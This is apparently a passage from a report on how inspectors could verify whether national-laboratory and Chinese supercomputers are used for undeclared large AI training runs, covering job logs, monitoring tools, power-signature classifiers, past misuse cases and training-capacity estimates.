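The scheduler automatically fills in the most useful fields in the job log. A user can give a job a misleading name but can't understate its size, because the scheduler must allocate nodes before the program can use them. Frontier's rules limit even the largest jobs to 12 hours, so a thirty-day run would appear as at least sixty consecutive jobs of the same size. Anyone with the log could find them in minutes by sorting the entries by project and adding up the node-hours.

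Finding the chain would not show which program produced it, because long climate and particle-physics simulations leave the same kind of chain. A verifier can therefore use the log to decide where to look, as the IBM employee who sorted job records in Beijing did, but needs other evidence to identify the program.

Several laboratories have released job logs that show how much detail these records can hold. Argonne publishes job histories for several of its machines with codes in place of user and project names, so a reader can total a user's node-hours but can't tell who the user is. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) matches a year's record of more than 840,000 jobs on Summit with power readings taken every second from over 4,600 nodes. The largest public collection probably comes from Fugaku, the Japanese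 machine that topped the TOP500 list from 2020 until 2022. *F-DATA* (Antici, Bartolini and colleagues, 2025) describes about 24 million Fugaku jobs from March 2021 to April 2024, with power use and counts of arithmetic and memory operations for each job. Sensitive fields, such as user and job names, are encoded.

These datasets show that a centre can release detailed logs without exposing its users. But operators released them after the fact and chose what to include. A verifier would want the records as they were created, with a way to confirm that nobody had removed any.

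### Libraries, files and sensors

Many centres also run tools to learn which software their users need and why some programs run slowly. Agrawal, Fahey and colleagues (2014) introduced one such tool, XALT, in *User Environment Tracking and Problem Detection with XALT*. It records the libraries (ready-made pieces of software) that go into a program when a programmer builds it. When a job starts, XALT records which program the job launched and in what software environment. Later versions can also list the packages that a Python program loads.

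Most training runs would show up clearly in such a record because they depend on a small number of AI frameworks, usually PyTorch, and on Nvidia or AMD libraries that combine results across thousands of processors. Renaming the program wouldn't remove these traces. But they would be weak evidence on their own, because plenty of declared science now uses the same libraries. The University of Michigan project that won a million node-hours on Aurora to build AI models of materials would presumably look the same in XALT as an undeclared language model, apart from its scale. XALT also misses some programs, depending on how users build and launch them, so a lack of AI libraries in its records would not rule out training.

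*24/7 Characterization of Petascale I/O Workloads* (Carns, Latham and colleagues, 2009) describes Darshan, an Argonne tool that summarizes how a program uses files. For each file, Darshan records how often the program opened it, how many bytes the program read and wrote, the sizes of the individual reads and writes, and when they happened. It doesn't copy the file's contents.

File use might distinguish training from simulation better than library names do. A training run reads a very large dataset in small batches. Ten trillion fragments of text, stored as 4-byte numbers, would take up 40 terabytes. The run also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which it can restart. A checkpoint usually stores three 32-bit numbers per parameter, which are the parameter itself and two running averages that guide its updates. At 12 bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters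 would write about 1.2 terabytes each time. Many simulations instead read a modest description of the starting conditions and write more and more output as they run. They also save restart files, some of them terabytes in size, so checkpoints alone wouldn't distinguish the two. A month of heavy reading from a fixed collection, with little written except checkpoints of identical size, would be much harder to explain as a climate simulation.

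Sensors in the nodes come closest to measuring the computation. On recent Nvidia processors, the company's monitoring software can report how much of the time the matrix units and the double-precision units are busy. A long job that kept the matrix units of thousands of processors working on 16-bit numbers, and hardly used double precision, would look far more like training than like a conventional simulation. A few simulation codes now use lower precision too, but they would have to use it for nearly all their arithmetic to give the same readings. If a verifier could have only one record besides the job log, these readings would probably be the best choice. However, centres don't always collect them and may not keep them for long, because a machine with tens of thousands of processors produces so many.

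### Misuse and how it came to light

The publicly known misuse cases mostly involve cryptocurrency, which people earn, or "mine", by running huge numbers of otherwise useless calculations. In 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had used more than $150,000 worth of supercomputer time at two universities to mine bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. The researcher claimed to have been testing the computers, but neither university had authorized any tests, and both concluded that the use was improper. The researcher had connected remotely, in one case through a site in Europe, possibly to hide the mining. A verifier would face a larger version of this problem. The researcher's excuse was technically plausible, and it failed because the universities could check it against what they had approved.

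The same year, Harvard University barred someone from its research computers for mining dogecoin, another cryptocurrency, on its Odyssey cluster. The cluster's staff told users that the mining had consumed significant resources.

Another case took place at Sarov, the Russian nuclear weapons laboratory that received IBM's illegally exported computers when it was called Arzamas-16. BBC News reported in February 2018 that the authorities had detained engineers there for trying to mine cryptocurrency on the laboratory's supercomputer, which was supposed to stay off the internet for security. When the engineers tried to connect it, the laboratory's security department noticed and called in the intelligence service. Unlike mining, a training run doesn't need a network connection once its data is on the machine, so the same monitoring might not detect it.

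In May 2020, supercomputing centres in Britain, Germany and Switzerland cut off user access after intruders got in with stolen logins. The security team of EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, linked one group of break-ins to mining the cryptocurrency Monero, and reported that in one incident the attackers ran their software only at night to avoid notice. The intruders still left traces in the login records.

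None of these thieves needed many nodes for long, because mining splits into independent pieces that can run on whichever nodes are free. A large training run needs thousands of nodes working together for weeks, which makes it much easier to notice. These cases are some evidence that a centre's staff would catch an outsider or rogue employee who tried to train a large model. They are much weaker evidence that staff would catch a run ordered by the director, because in every case the people who investigated wanted to stop the misuse.

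### Recognizing programs by their behaviour

Concern about misuse led computer security researcher Sean Peisert and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to ask whether a centre could identify a program without trusting its name. They began with the messages that processors exchange. In a weather simulation, each processor exchanges data mostly with its neighbours, while other methods send data between every pair. When processors are drawn as dots and exchanges as lines, different kinds of program produce different patterns.

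Whalen, Peisert and Bishop (2013), in *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations*, tried this on hundreds of gigabytes of communication logs from 29 scientific programs. Bayesian networks and random forests, two statistical methods that learn from labelled examples, could both tell the programs apart without any prior description of them. DeMasi, Samak and Bailey (2013), also at Berkeley, used performance logs from real users' runs in *Identifying HPC Codes via Performance Logs and Machine Learning*. Their method identified the right program more than 93 percent of the time. Accuracy rose above 97 percent when the method could label runs unlike any known program as "other". The second version suits a verifier better, because an undeclared program would not be on the list of expected ones.

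Both approaches need software on the machine to record the messages. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) instead used electrical power, which a meter can measure from outside the computer. A program's power draw rises and falls in a characteristic way as it alternates between heavy arithmetic and waiting for memory. Copos and Peisert ran a variety of scientific benchmark programs on a rack of computers at Berkeley and trained a classifier to identify particular programs from the rack's power readings. They reported precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of actual runs that the method catches) of up to 95 percent, despite noise from other activity. A single rack running known benchmarks is an easier setting than Frontier, where dozens of unfamiliar jobs may run at once.

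Karimi and colleagues (2024) studied a full-sized machine in *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, using the power profiles of more than 60,000 jobs that ran on Summit in 2021. They used a neural network to condense each profile into a short list of features, then grouped the jobs by the shape of their power use. They also trained a classifier to decide whether a newly finished job belonged to a known group. This is a more realistic test, but it groups jobs by power use, not by program. Two very different programs could fall into the same group, and one program could appear in several groups if people ran it on different problems. High accuracy would therefore not mean that the method could recognize AI training.

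Köhler and colleagues (2021) also identified supercomputer workloads by their power signatures. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, lists this work with the studies by Copos and Peisert and by Karimi's group, and points out that all three assume an operator who isn't trying to hide anything. That assumption was reasonable because the researchers wanted to help operators monitor their users or save energy. But their accuracy figures don't apply to a suspect laboratory, which could alter the workload or, if it supplied the measurements, alter those too. By 2026, researchers had begun to test classifiers against dishonest operators.

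Even if nobody falsified the data, a classifier that was wrong about 3 percent of Summit's 840,000 jobs in a year would make about 25,000 mistakes. A verifier could avoid most of them by ignoring small jobs. That would leave perhaps a few dozen chains of large jobs to examine, and asking the scientists what they were doing might be quicker than using a classifier.

### When the operator keeps the log

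All of these systems let an honest operator catch a dishonest user. When a verifier checks a declared workload, however, the suspect is the operator, who runs the scheduler, installs XALT and Darshan, and stores the data they collect. Someone with administrator access could delete a job's record, assign the job to another project or switch off the monitoring while it ran.

Proposals for regulating commercial AI partly avoid this difficulty by relying on a third party. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies could record their customers' computing and check whether a customer was training a large model, mostly with information they already have. A cloud company may lose some business by reporting a customer, but the customer can't edit the company's records. A national laboratory that trains its own model is both the customer and the provider.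 The paper proposes that the rules also cover AI developers that own their data centres, but their records would not come from an independent party.

The verifier's best chance would be to compare the log with records that the laboratory doesn't control, many of which are held by scientists. Shankar (2025) reports that Oak Ridge has 1,954 users a year, from 301 institutions in 25 countries. A project's leader usually knows roughly how much time the team has used, because the centres require progress reports and ALCC emails investigators their current usage before it cuts an award. If the log attributed 2 million node-hours to a university chemist whose own messages showed 700,000, the laboratory would have to explain the difference. To avoid such a discrepancy, it would need the chemist's cooperation or a made-up project whose members could answer questions convincingly. Asking the leaders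 of the fifty INCITE projects on Frontier about their usage would cover well over half of the awarded time.

Published papers offer a slower check. INCITE expects authors to acknowledge the computing time they received, and Shankar counts 6,300 peer-reviewed papers from work at Oak Ridge since 2012. A project that used a million node-hours and published nothing for three years would be worth questioning. But research fails for ordinary reasons, and there is no fixed number of papers per node-hour, so a missing paper could justify little more than an interview.

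Electricity bills come from the utility, so a laboratory would find them hard to falsify without the utility's help. The bills could expose a machine that drew full power while its log showed it idle or under repair. This matters because Frontier's awards don't cover about 24 million node-hours a year. The bills couldn't expose a training run logged as someone's simulation, since the power use would be about as expected. Interviews with users would help detect such runs, so the two checks are much more useful together than separately.

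Argonne has long had a public web page that shows the jobs currently running on its machines, with their projects and sizes. The laboratory supplies the information, but anyone who saved the page every hour would have a record that the laboratory could not revise later. To hide a run, a laboratory would then have to keep its false account consistent from the start, before it knew what a verifier would ask.

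Most of these checks depend on the presence of outsiders. Berrill and colleagues tell applicants that the INCITE machines may not hold classified information or data on the development of nuclear weapons. This rule is one reason foreign academics can use the machines. El Capitan exists largely for classified and nuclear weapons work. Its main users are weapons scientists with security clearances, who publish less and couldn't freely answer a foreign inspector's questions about how they had used their node-hours.

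## 2018 to 2024: AI training reaches the laboratory machines, and how large a run they could hold

Laboratory scientists began large-scale AI training openly, as part of climate research. In 2018 a team from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Oak Ridge and the chip maker Nvidia used Summit, then Oak Ridge's largest machine, to train a neural network to find extreme weather in climate simulations. The network learned to mark which pixels of a weather map belonged to a feature such as an atmospheric river, a long band of moist air. OLCF's *Berkeley Lab, Oak Ridge, NVIDIA Team Breaks Exaop Barrier* (2018) called the team's program the first in deep learning to pass 10^18 operations a second.

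The SC18 conference abstract *Exascale Deep Learning for Climate Analytics* (2018) reports that the training used 27,360 GPUs. That was nearly all of Summit's GPUs, or graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI training and in many supercomputers. The training sustained 999 petaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic, according to *Deploying Scientific AI Networks at Petaflop Scale* (2020). Berkeley Lab (2018) announced that the team had won a share of the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing.

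"Climate science" therefore already accurately described a training run that filled a whole leadership-class machine. The run was also large for its time. At that speed, Summit could have done 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days, far more than anyone had then used for a language model. But the run was difficult to sustain. ASCAC's *Exascale Deep Learning for Climate Analytics* (2018), a set of slides for an Energy Department advisory committee, lists the problems of feeding in a 20-terabyte dataset fast enough and combining about 50 megabytes of results across all 27,360 GPUs after every step.

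Language models came next, at first trained on proteins instead of text. *ProtTrans* (2020) used Summit to train models on large databases of protein sequences, treating each protein much like a sentence. *ORBIT* (2024) describes a climate model with 113 billion parameters that Oak Ridge scientists built on Frontier, and reports a sustained training speed of 1.6 exaflop/s. By then Oak Ridge had also tested ordinary text models on Frontier, including one with a trillion parameters.

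### The trillion-parameter test

In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023) studied how best to divide a very large model among Frontier's processors. A trillion-parameter model needs at least 14 terabytes of memory during training, and each GPU, as they counted them, had 64 gigabytes. They split each layer across the eight GPUs of one node, because the pieces of a layer constantly exchange results and the links inside a node are the fastest. They then spread successive groups of layers over 64 nodes, which passed small batches of text along as on an assembly line. One copy of the model took up 512 GPUs, and the largest test ran six copies at once on different text, using 3,072 GPUs.

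Each GPU achieved 61.2 teraflop/s (trillion operations a second) in 16-bit arithmetic, or 31.96 percent of its theoretical peak of 191.5. Smaller models, with 22 billion and 175 billion parameters, reached 38 and 36 percent. Speed per GPU held steady as the number of model copies rose from two to six, provided the amount of text per step grew in proportion. Adding GPUs while keeping the total text per step fixed reduced efficiency to 87 percent.

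The team timed the trillion-parameter model for only ten steps. The laboratory's announcement, ORNL's *Going big*, says that the training ran for a few hours on about 100 million tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common rule puts the cost of training at six operations per parameter per token, so 100 million tokens would take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP on the largest model. Dash and colleagues estimate that a full run on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26, which is 200,000 times as much. On the same part of Frontier it would last about twenty years. (The laboratory described its test data as a ten-thousandth of what a full run needs, but that assumes a training set of only a trillion tokens.)

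Several headlines nevertheless wrongly announced that Frontier had trained a trillion-parameter model. The Next Platform's *Sometimes The Best AI Accelerator Is The 37,888 GPUs You Already Have* made the same mistake in its second paragraph. Lockwood corrected it in *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier*, explaining that the researchers had put some data through a model to measure speed and had no trained model at the end. A member of the team told the laboratory's press office that they "didn't get anywhere near the finish line". A list of past laboratory runs compiled from news reports would therefore include a run of about 10^26 FLOP that never took place.

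### What counts as a GPU

The reports also disagree about how much of Frontier the test used, because "GPU" can mean either a card or a chip. Each of Frontier's AMD MI250X cards carries two chips, and software treats each chip as a separate GPU. Dash and colleagues say in a footnote that they count chips, so their 3,072 GPUs are 1,536 cards on 384 nodes, about 4 percent of Frontier. The Next Platform took the 3,072 GPUs to be cards, which would have been 8 percent of the machine.

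An inspector who confuses cards with chips could easily get a capacity estimate wrong by a factor of two. Frontier has 37,888 cards, or 75,776 chips. Peak 16-bit speed is 383 teraflop/s per card and 191.5 per chip, and the processor count has to match the speed used. The same mistake is possible with Aurora, because each of its Intel GPUs contains two "tiles" that researchers often count separately.

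The next big language-model test on Frontier used AxoNN, open-source training software from a group led by the University of Maryland. OLCF reported 1.38 exaflop/s on "approximately 16,000" GPUs, this time counting cards rather than chips. *Democratizing AI* (Singh, Singhania and colleagues, 2025) gives the same result for 32,768 chips, which is 16,384 cards on 4,096 nodes. That is 43 percent of Frontier, more than ten times the share used in the earlier study. The computing time came through INCITE, so this run was also declared as scientific work.

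AxoNN's speed was only 22 percent of peak. Compared with a test on 512 chips, efficiency fell to 88 percent on 8,192 chips, 79 percent on 16,384 and 53.5 percent on 32,768, because the chips spent more time waiting for one another's results. Each test again lasted only ten steps. *ORBIT-2* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) later did somewhat better with a climate model, sustaining up to 1.8 exaflop/s on 32,768 GPUs. If "GPUs" there also means chips, as seems likely, the speed was 29 percent of peak.

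### How large a run Frontier could hold

The size of run that a machine could complete is the product of four numbers:

FLOP = processors × peak speed × fraction of peak achieved × time in seconds

Frontier's 37,888 cards, at 383 teraflop/s each, have a combined peak of about 1.45 × 10^19 operations a second. At the 32 percent of peak that Dash and colleagues measured, the machine would do about 4.6 × 10^18 a second, or 4 × 10^23 a day. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take 2.5 days, one of 10^25 would take 25 days and one of 10^26 would take 250 days. These three sizes roughly span the limits used in laws and treaty proposals. At six operations per parameter per token, 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens, and 10^26 is enough to train one with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens.

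The 37,888 cards correspond to the 9,472 nodes that *Boosting Earth System Model Outputs And Saving PetaBytes in their Storage* (2024) lists. Those nodes provide 83 million node-hours a year. With the newer count of 9,856 nodes, which *Towards exascale fully relativistic pseudopotential density functional theory calculations* (2026) also gives, each run would be about 4 percent shorter. It would still need the same number of node-hours, because that depends only on how fast each node works.

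At 32 percent of peak, 10^24 FLOP takes about 0.57 million node-hours on Frontier, which is an ordinary amount for one project. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* tells applicants to expect between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours for 2027. One nuclear physics project in INCITE's 2026 list has a million node-hours on Frontier and 1.2 million on Aurora. There is nothing odd about that award, but its Frontier portion alone would be enough for a run of nearly 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take 25 days on a tenth of Frontier's nodes, and in the job log it would look like any other long, mid-sized project.

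A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 5.7 million node-hours, about three times INCITE's usual upper limit and nearly all the time that Oak Ridge's director can give out in a year. The laboratory would have to spread it over several invented projects or leave it out of the awards. The run would take about a quarter of the roughly 24 million node-hours a year that the awards don't cover, although much of that time is probably unusable.

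A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 57 million node-hours, which is 68 percent of what Frontier could supply in a year and more than 90 percent of the time available for awards. Scientists at hundreds of institutions would lose their access for most of a year and would ask why.

These estimates come from short tests and are probably optimistic for runs that use most of Frontier. None of the language-model tests above used more than 43 percent of it. Dash and colleagues warn that a model may stop learning properly if it processes too much text between updates. They knew of no open language model that had used more than 16 million tokens per update. Filling all of Frontier with copies of their trillion-parameter model, each processing as much text as in their test, would take about 485 million tokens per update. Singh and colleagues kept to 16.8 million, which is one reason their efficiency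 fell so far.

At AxoNN's 22 percent of peak instead of 32 percent, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take Frontier a full, uninterrupted year. The smallest run would still use only about 0.8 million node-hours. The uncertainty about utilization therefore matters most for large runs, which would be hard to hide at either rate.

In its favour, 32 percent is normal elsewhere. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) reports 320 to 395 teraflop/s from each Nvidia H100 processor on several European public machines, or 32 to 40 percent of peak, though with only hundreds of processors at a time.

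### Aurora and El Capitan

Aurora has a better measurement because researchers trained on almost all of it. *AERIS* (2025) describes an AI weather model with 40 billion parameters that ran on 10,080 of Aurora's 10,624 nodes and sustained 10.21 exaflop/s, about 37 percent of peak. The timing included loading the data and combining results between processors. This is more than twice the training speed estimated for Frontier, mainly because of Aurora's hardware, although Aurora is slower on the TOP500's double-precision benchmark. Allen, Anchell and colleagues (2025), in *Aurora*, list 63,744 GPUs, each of which reached about 420 teraflop/s in 16-bit tests.

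A rough estimate of El Capitan's training speed has to start from its mixed-precision benchmark score, which is 1.46 times Frontier's and 1.43 times Aurora's. Scaling those machines' training speeds by the same ratios gives between 6.8 and 14.6 exaflop/s.

| Machine | Assumed training speed (exaflop/s) | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Node-hours for 10^26 FLOP, with share of a year's supply |
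|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 4.6 | 2.5 days | 25 days | 250 days | 57 million (68%) |
| Aurora | 10.2 | 1.1 days | 11 days | 113 days | 27 million (29%) |
| El Capitan | 6.8–14.6 | 0.8–1.7 days | 8–17 days | 79–170 days | 21–45 million (22–47%) |

Aurora's figures are the most worrying for a verifier. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 2.7 million node-hours there, not much more than one large INCITE award. Part of the difference from Frontier may come from the type of model, since AERIS works on weather maps and the Frontier studies mostly tested text models. But language models have also scaled well on Aurora. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026), a model with 220 billion parameters kept about 90 percent of its efficiency when training expanded from 32 nodes to 1,024, though that is still only a tenth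 of the machine.

Legitimate projects could approach or exceed a low limit on training compute. The AERIS team expected that training their weather model at full speed would take about 15 hours, which works out to roughly 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. OLCF lists a 2026 award of 550,000 node-hours on Aurora to Rama Ranganathan of the University of Chicago for an AI project. If the project used all of that time for training at AERIS's speed, it would use about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, scientists running a project that large would need an exemption or have to stop, and every exemption would give an operator another plausible explanation for a large run.

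A training run on El Capitan would not need an award of computing time from an outside panel, and the machine's users can't discuss their work. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take between 1 and 2.5 weeks. Based on the table, even a run of 10^26 FLOP might leave more than half of the year for weapons simulations.

### Software, data and staff

A large run needs more than enough processors, and in 2023 the most obvious gap was software. Developers had written the standard training programs for Nvidia's chips, but Frontier used AMD's. Dash and colleagues had to convert part of the code, turn off a feature that built pieces of the program while it ran, and get AMD's help to replace some missing libraries. Singh and colleagues found that one of the standard programs trained unstably on Frontier and switched to another. They also found that one type of matrix multiplication was running at 6 percent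 of peak. Arranging the calculation differently cut the computing time for each step of their 320-billion-parameter model from 30 seconds to 13.

Such problems delay a first attempt much more than later ones, because researchers publish their solutions. AxoNN, for example, is free to download. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) describes a way to keep more of the traffic between processors inside each node. In tests on up to 48 nodes, this raised speed per GPU by 71 percent over an already improved method. Lockwood concluded from the Oak Ridge study that moving to AMD's chips had not taken heroic effort. By 2026 software was probably a minor obstacle at laboratories with an open AI programme.

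Hardware failures are a more lasting difficulty. Allen and colleagues say that Aurora's parts fail about as often as those in large commercial AI clusters. Vooturi and colleagues therefore requested a few spare nodes with each job, so that their software could replace a failed node and restart. They also kept two checkpoints and always overwrote the older one, in case a failure struck during saving. Some faulty nodes kept running but produced invalid numbers, which could have ruined the whole model, so the software checked every processor's results during the run. These precautions leave traces that an inspector might notice, such as jobs that repeatedly request slightly more nodes than they use, or two sets of very large files that are overwritten alternately.

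Storage would not limit such a run. Lockwood estimates that the training text for a trillion-parameter model would occupy between 60 and 800 terabytes, and Aurora's main storage system holds about 220,000. Text is not hard to obtain either. Dash and colleagues mention a public collection of 30 trillion tokens, nearly twice what a trillion-parameter run of 10^26 FLOP would need, although much of it may be of poor quality. A huge store of general web text would be strange on a machine declared as a climate simulator, but expected on one with a declared language-model project.

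A secret run of 10^24 FLOP might need only a dozen or so specialists, so few people could reveal it to an inspector. The paper by Vooturi and colleagues has four authors, all at Intel, and the first Frontier study has eight. Both groups had help from laboratory staff, however, and making a competitive model takes many trial runs and a lot of further work after the main one. A much larger group of scientists would notice missing computing time, but only if the run were big enough to displace their work.

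### Compared with the commercial sites

When the climate team trained on Summit in 2018, a national laboratory had one of the best machines in the world for AI. Companies soon overtook the laboratories. Singh and colleagues compare their 1.38 exaflop/s with a Google test that reached 4.48 exaflop/s on more than 50,000 of its own AI chips. AERIS has since passed Google's figure, but by then companies were building much larger systems.

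Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* estimated in September 2026 that xAI's Colossus 2 was the largest AI site in operation, with 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. That is 38 times the 24.6 megawatts that TOP500 (2026) lists for Frontier, 32 times El Capitan's figure and 24 times Aurora's. At Frontier's training throughput per megawatt, Colossus 2 could do about 180 exaflop/s and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than a week. In a hundred days it could do 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take Frontier more than ten years. The real gap is probably wider, because the chips at Colossus 2 are several years newer.

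By this comparison, the laboratory machines are too small to matter. A government trying to secretly match the leading companies would gain little from Frontier or El Capitan and would lose much of the science or weapons work it bought the machine to do. If the only worry is a hidden model more capable than any public one, inspectors should spend their time on the big commercial sites and on undeclared buildings.

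The comparison means much less once a limit is in force, because no one could legally train a model above the limit and Colossus 2 would presumably be under inspection. The computing power that inspectors couldn't check would matter instead. Any of the three American machines could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in a weekend or so, using less than 1 percent of its yearly node-hours. Exceeding a limit of 10^26 would tie up most of Frontier for the better part of a year. The cover that a scientific supercomputer offers therefore depends heavily on where governments set the limit, and a stricter limit makes the laboratories harder to check.

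The completed language models that laboratories have publicly described so far are well below any of these sizes. The largest that Vooturi and colleagues trained on their full dataset of 4 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, a thirtieth of the lowest limit considered here. They trained two models with that amount of computation. One was a conventional model with about a billion parameters, and the other had seven billion but used only about a billion of them for each token. The second model averaged 67 percent across nine standard tests, against 60 for the first, and had matched the first model's final score after an eighth of the training. If designs keep improving in this way, governments would have to lower the limit over time to hold capability steady, and more of the laboratories' ordinary awards would then be large enough to exceed it.

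## 2019 to 2026: China's unlisted machines and the return of LineShine

The capacity estimates for Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan start from published processor counts and speeds. For several years outsiders could not make the same calculation with much confidence for China's newest supercomputers, because the centres running them had stopped sending results to the TOP500. The United States was cutting off American technology to the organizations that built and ran the machines, and publicity may have made that more likely, so the centres had a reason for secrecy unrelated to AI. A verifier who took their secrecy as a sign of hidden training could easily be wrong.

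### The Entity List and the TOP500

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations that need a special licence to receive American goods. Three rounds of additions covered most of China's large supercomputing bodies. The Federal Register (2015) lists the first group. The reasons below come from two later rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) and *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021).

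| Date | Bodies added | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | National University of Defense Technology (NUDT); centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | NUDT used American parts in supercomputers that officials believed supported nuclear and military simulation |
| June 2019 | The manufacturer Sugon and three chip affiliates; Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | Sugon had acknowledged military customers, and a military research institute owned the Wuxi body |
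| April 2021 | Centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou; three chip designers | They bought American goods for work supporting China's military, its modernization or weapons of mass destruction |

Officials made the accusations in these rules without publishing the evidence. They needed only "reasonable cause to believe" that a body threatened American interests, a much lower standard than a government would need to accuse another of breaking a treaty. The 2021 rule gives a single reason for all seven bodies and joins its parts with "and/or", so a reader can't tell whether officials suspected the Shenzhen centre of weapons work or of something milder. The 2019 rule is more specific, saying that NUDT had kept buying goods under another name and at four unlisted addresses. A Russian weapons laboratory had similarly used an unfamiliar name to buy American computers in the 1990s.

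China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, after the listings of Sugon and the Wuxi centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. Lockwood (2026), in *ISC'26 recap*, dates the absence from 2016, while a Reuters report in The Standard's *China beats US with worlds fastest supercomputer* (2026) calls LineShine the country's first listing in three years. The dates probably refer to different things. Sunway TaihuLight, the last Chinese machine to lead the list before LineShine, appeared in 2016, and smaller Chinese systems kept joining for some years afterwards.

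The number of Chinese systems on the TOP500 list also fell, from 47 in June 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500*) to 30 in June 2026 (*TOP500 June 2026*, 2026) and 18 in November 2026 (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). By then China had the fastest machine on the list, so the number of entries is a poor guide to the country's computing power.

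At a conference in June 2026, James Lin, who helps run the supercomputing centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, showed a slide matching Chinese TOP500 entries to institutions on the Entity List. Lockwood's summary was that Washington had turned the ranking into a "hitlist". The match doesn't prove that the ranking caused the sanctions. The official reasons concern military use, and a centre with a very large machine would have attracted attention anyway. But Chinese researchers seem to have believed that it did. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, has said for years that they told him they lacked permission to submit results, and that the aim was to avoid American attention.

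### What the papers gave away

Scientists at the centres kept publishing, however, and two exascale machines became known mainly through papers competing for the Gordon Bell Prize. They are the successor to Sunway TaihuLight at Wuxi, which outsiders call OceanLight, and Tianhe-3, which NUDT built. Entrants have an incentive to report how many processors they used and how fast their program ran, because those figures help them win.

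The Sunway machine's size is fairly well established. Liu and colleagues (2021) won the prize for simulating a quantum computer on about 41.9 million cores, or 107,520 processors at 390 cores each. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) reports 102,400 nodes with one processor each, about 5 percent fewer. It also gives each processor's peak speed, which works out to 1.4 exaflop/s for the whole machine in double precision and 5.7 exaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

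Its power use is much less certain. In October 2021 The Next Platform, citing an unnamed source, reported an HPL result of 1.05 exaflop/s at about 35 megawatts. The speed is plausible because it is 74 percent of the peak calculated above, the same share that TaihuLight achieved, but there is no comparable support for the power figure. Outsiders know less about Tianhe-3 because it has no official TOP500 entry for speed or power.

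In *BaGuaLu*, Ma, He and colleagues (2022) trained AI models on almost the whole Sunway machine, using 96,000 processors with more than 37 million cores in total. A model with 14.5 trillion parameters ran at just over 1 exaflop/s in mixed precision, and the software could also handle one with 174 trillion. Both are far larger than the trillion-parameter model tested on Frontier, but their parameter counts overstate the amount of computation because BaGuaLu uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. The team measured throughput and didn't produce a finished model of either size.

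BaGuaLu's speed was about 19 percent of the processors' 16-bit peak. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take the machine 12 days, and a run of 10^26 would take more than three years. Software has probably improved since, but even at 32 percent of peak the larger run would take nearly two years.

### LineShine goes public

Work on LineShine's hardware began in 2023, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). The flame-simulation paper of August 2025 described a 256-node pilot system with the same LX2 processors, so information about the chip was available ten months before the machine topped the list. The Shenzhen centre revealed the full project at a conference in April 2026 and then expanded the machine to 92 computing cabinets by mid-June, according to *TOP500 June 2026*.

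TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (23 June 2026) reported that LineShine was the first listed machine to pass 2 exaflop/s in double precision. It reached that speed without GPUs, using 13.8 million cores in general-purpose processors, with two processors per node.

It is unclear why the centre disclosed the machine. Dongarra heard in China that the builders had used no government money and so felt free to submit it, according to a New York Times report that Lockwood quotes. That is hard to reconcile with the 2021 sanctions rule, which lists the machine's builder, Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, as another name for the national centre. Lockwood also heard that the designers had to fight officials for permission. A simpler explanation is that the centre had less to lose from publicity, because it had already been under sanctions on the Entity List for five years and had built the machine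 mostly from Chinese parts.

The centre still hasn't said who makes the processor or by what process. Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, attributes the chip to Huawei, and Lockwood suspects that foreign factories may have handled some of the manufacturing or assembly. If so, withholding these details would protect suppliers. We can infer little from the omission about the programs that run on the machine, which the designers have been eager to publicize.

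### Why 42 megawatts overstates the machine's training capacity

LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, 42 percent more than El Capitan, but its mixed-precision score is less than half as high. The main reason is its processor, the LX2, which is only four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in double precision, while the accelerators in some AI-oriented supercomputers are more than ten times as fast. Each LX2 core has its own small matrix unit. Lockwood expects these units to work well on the small or oddly shaped matrices common in simulation, but to use more energy per operation than the larger units in GPUs. Language models mostly multiply very large matrices, which suit GPUs.

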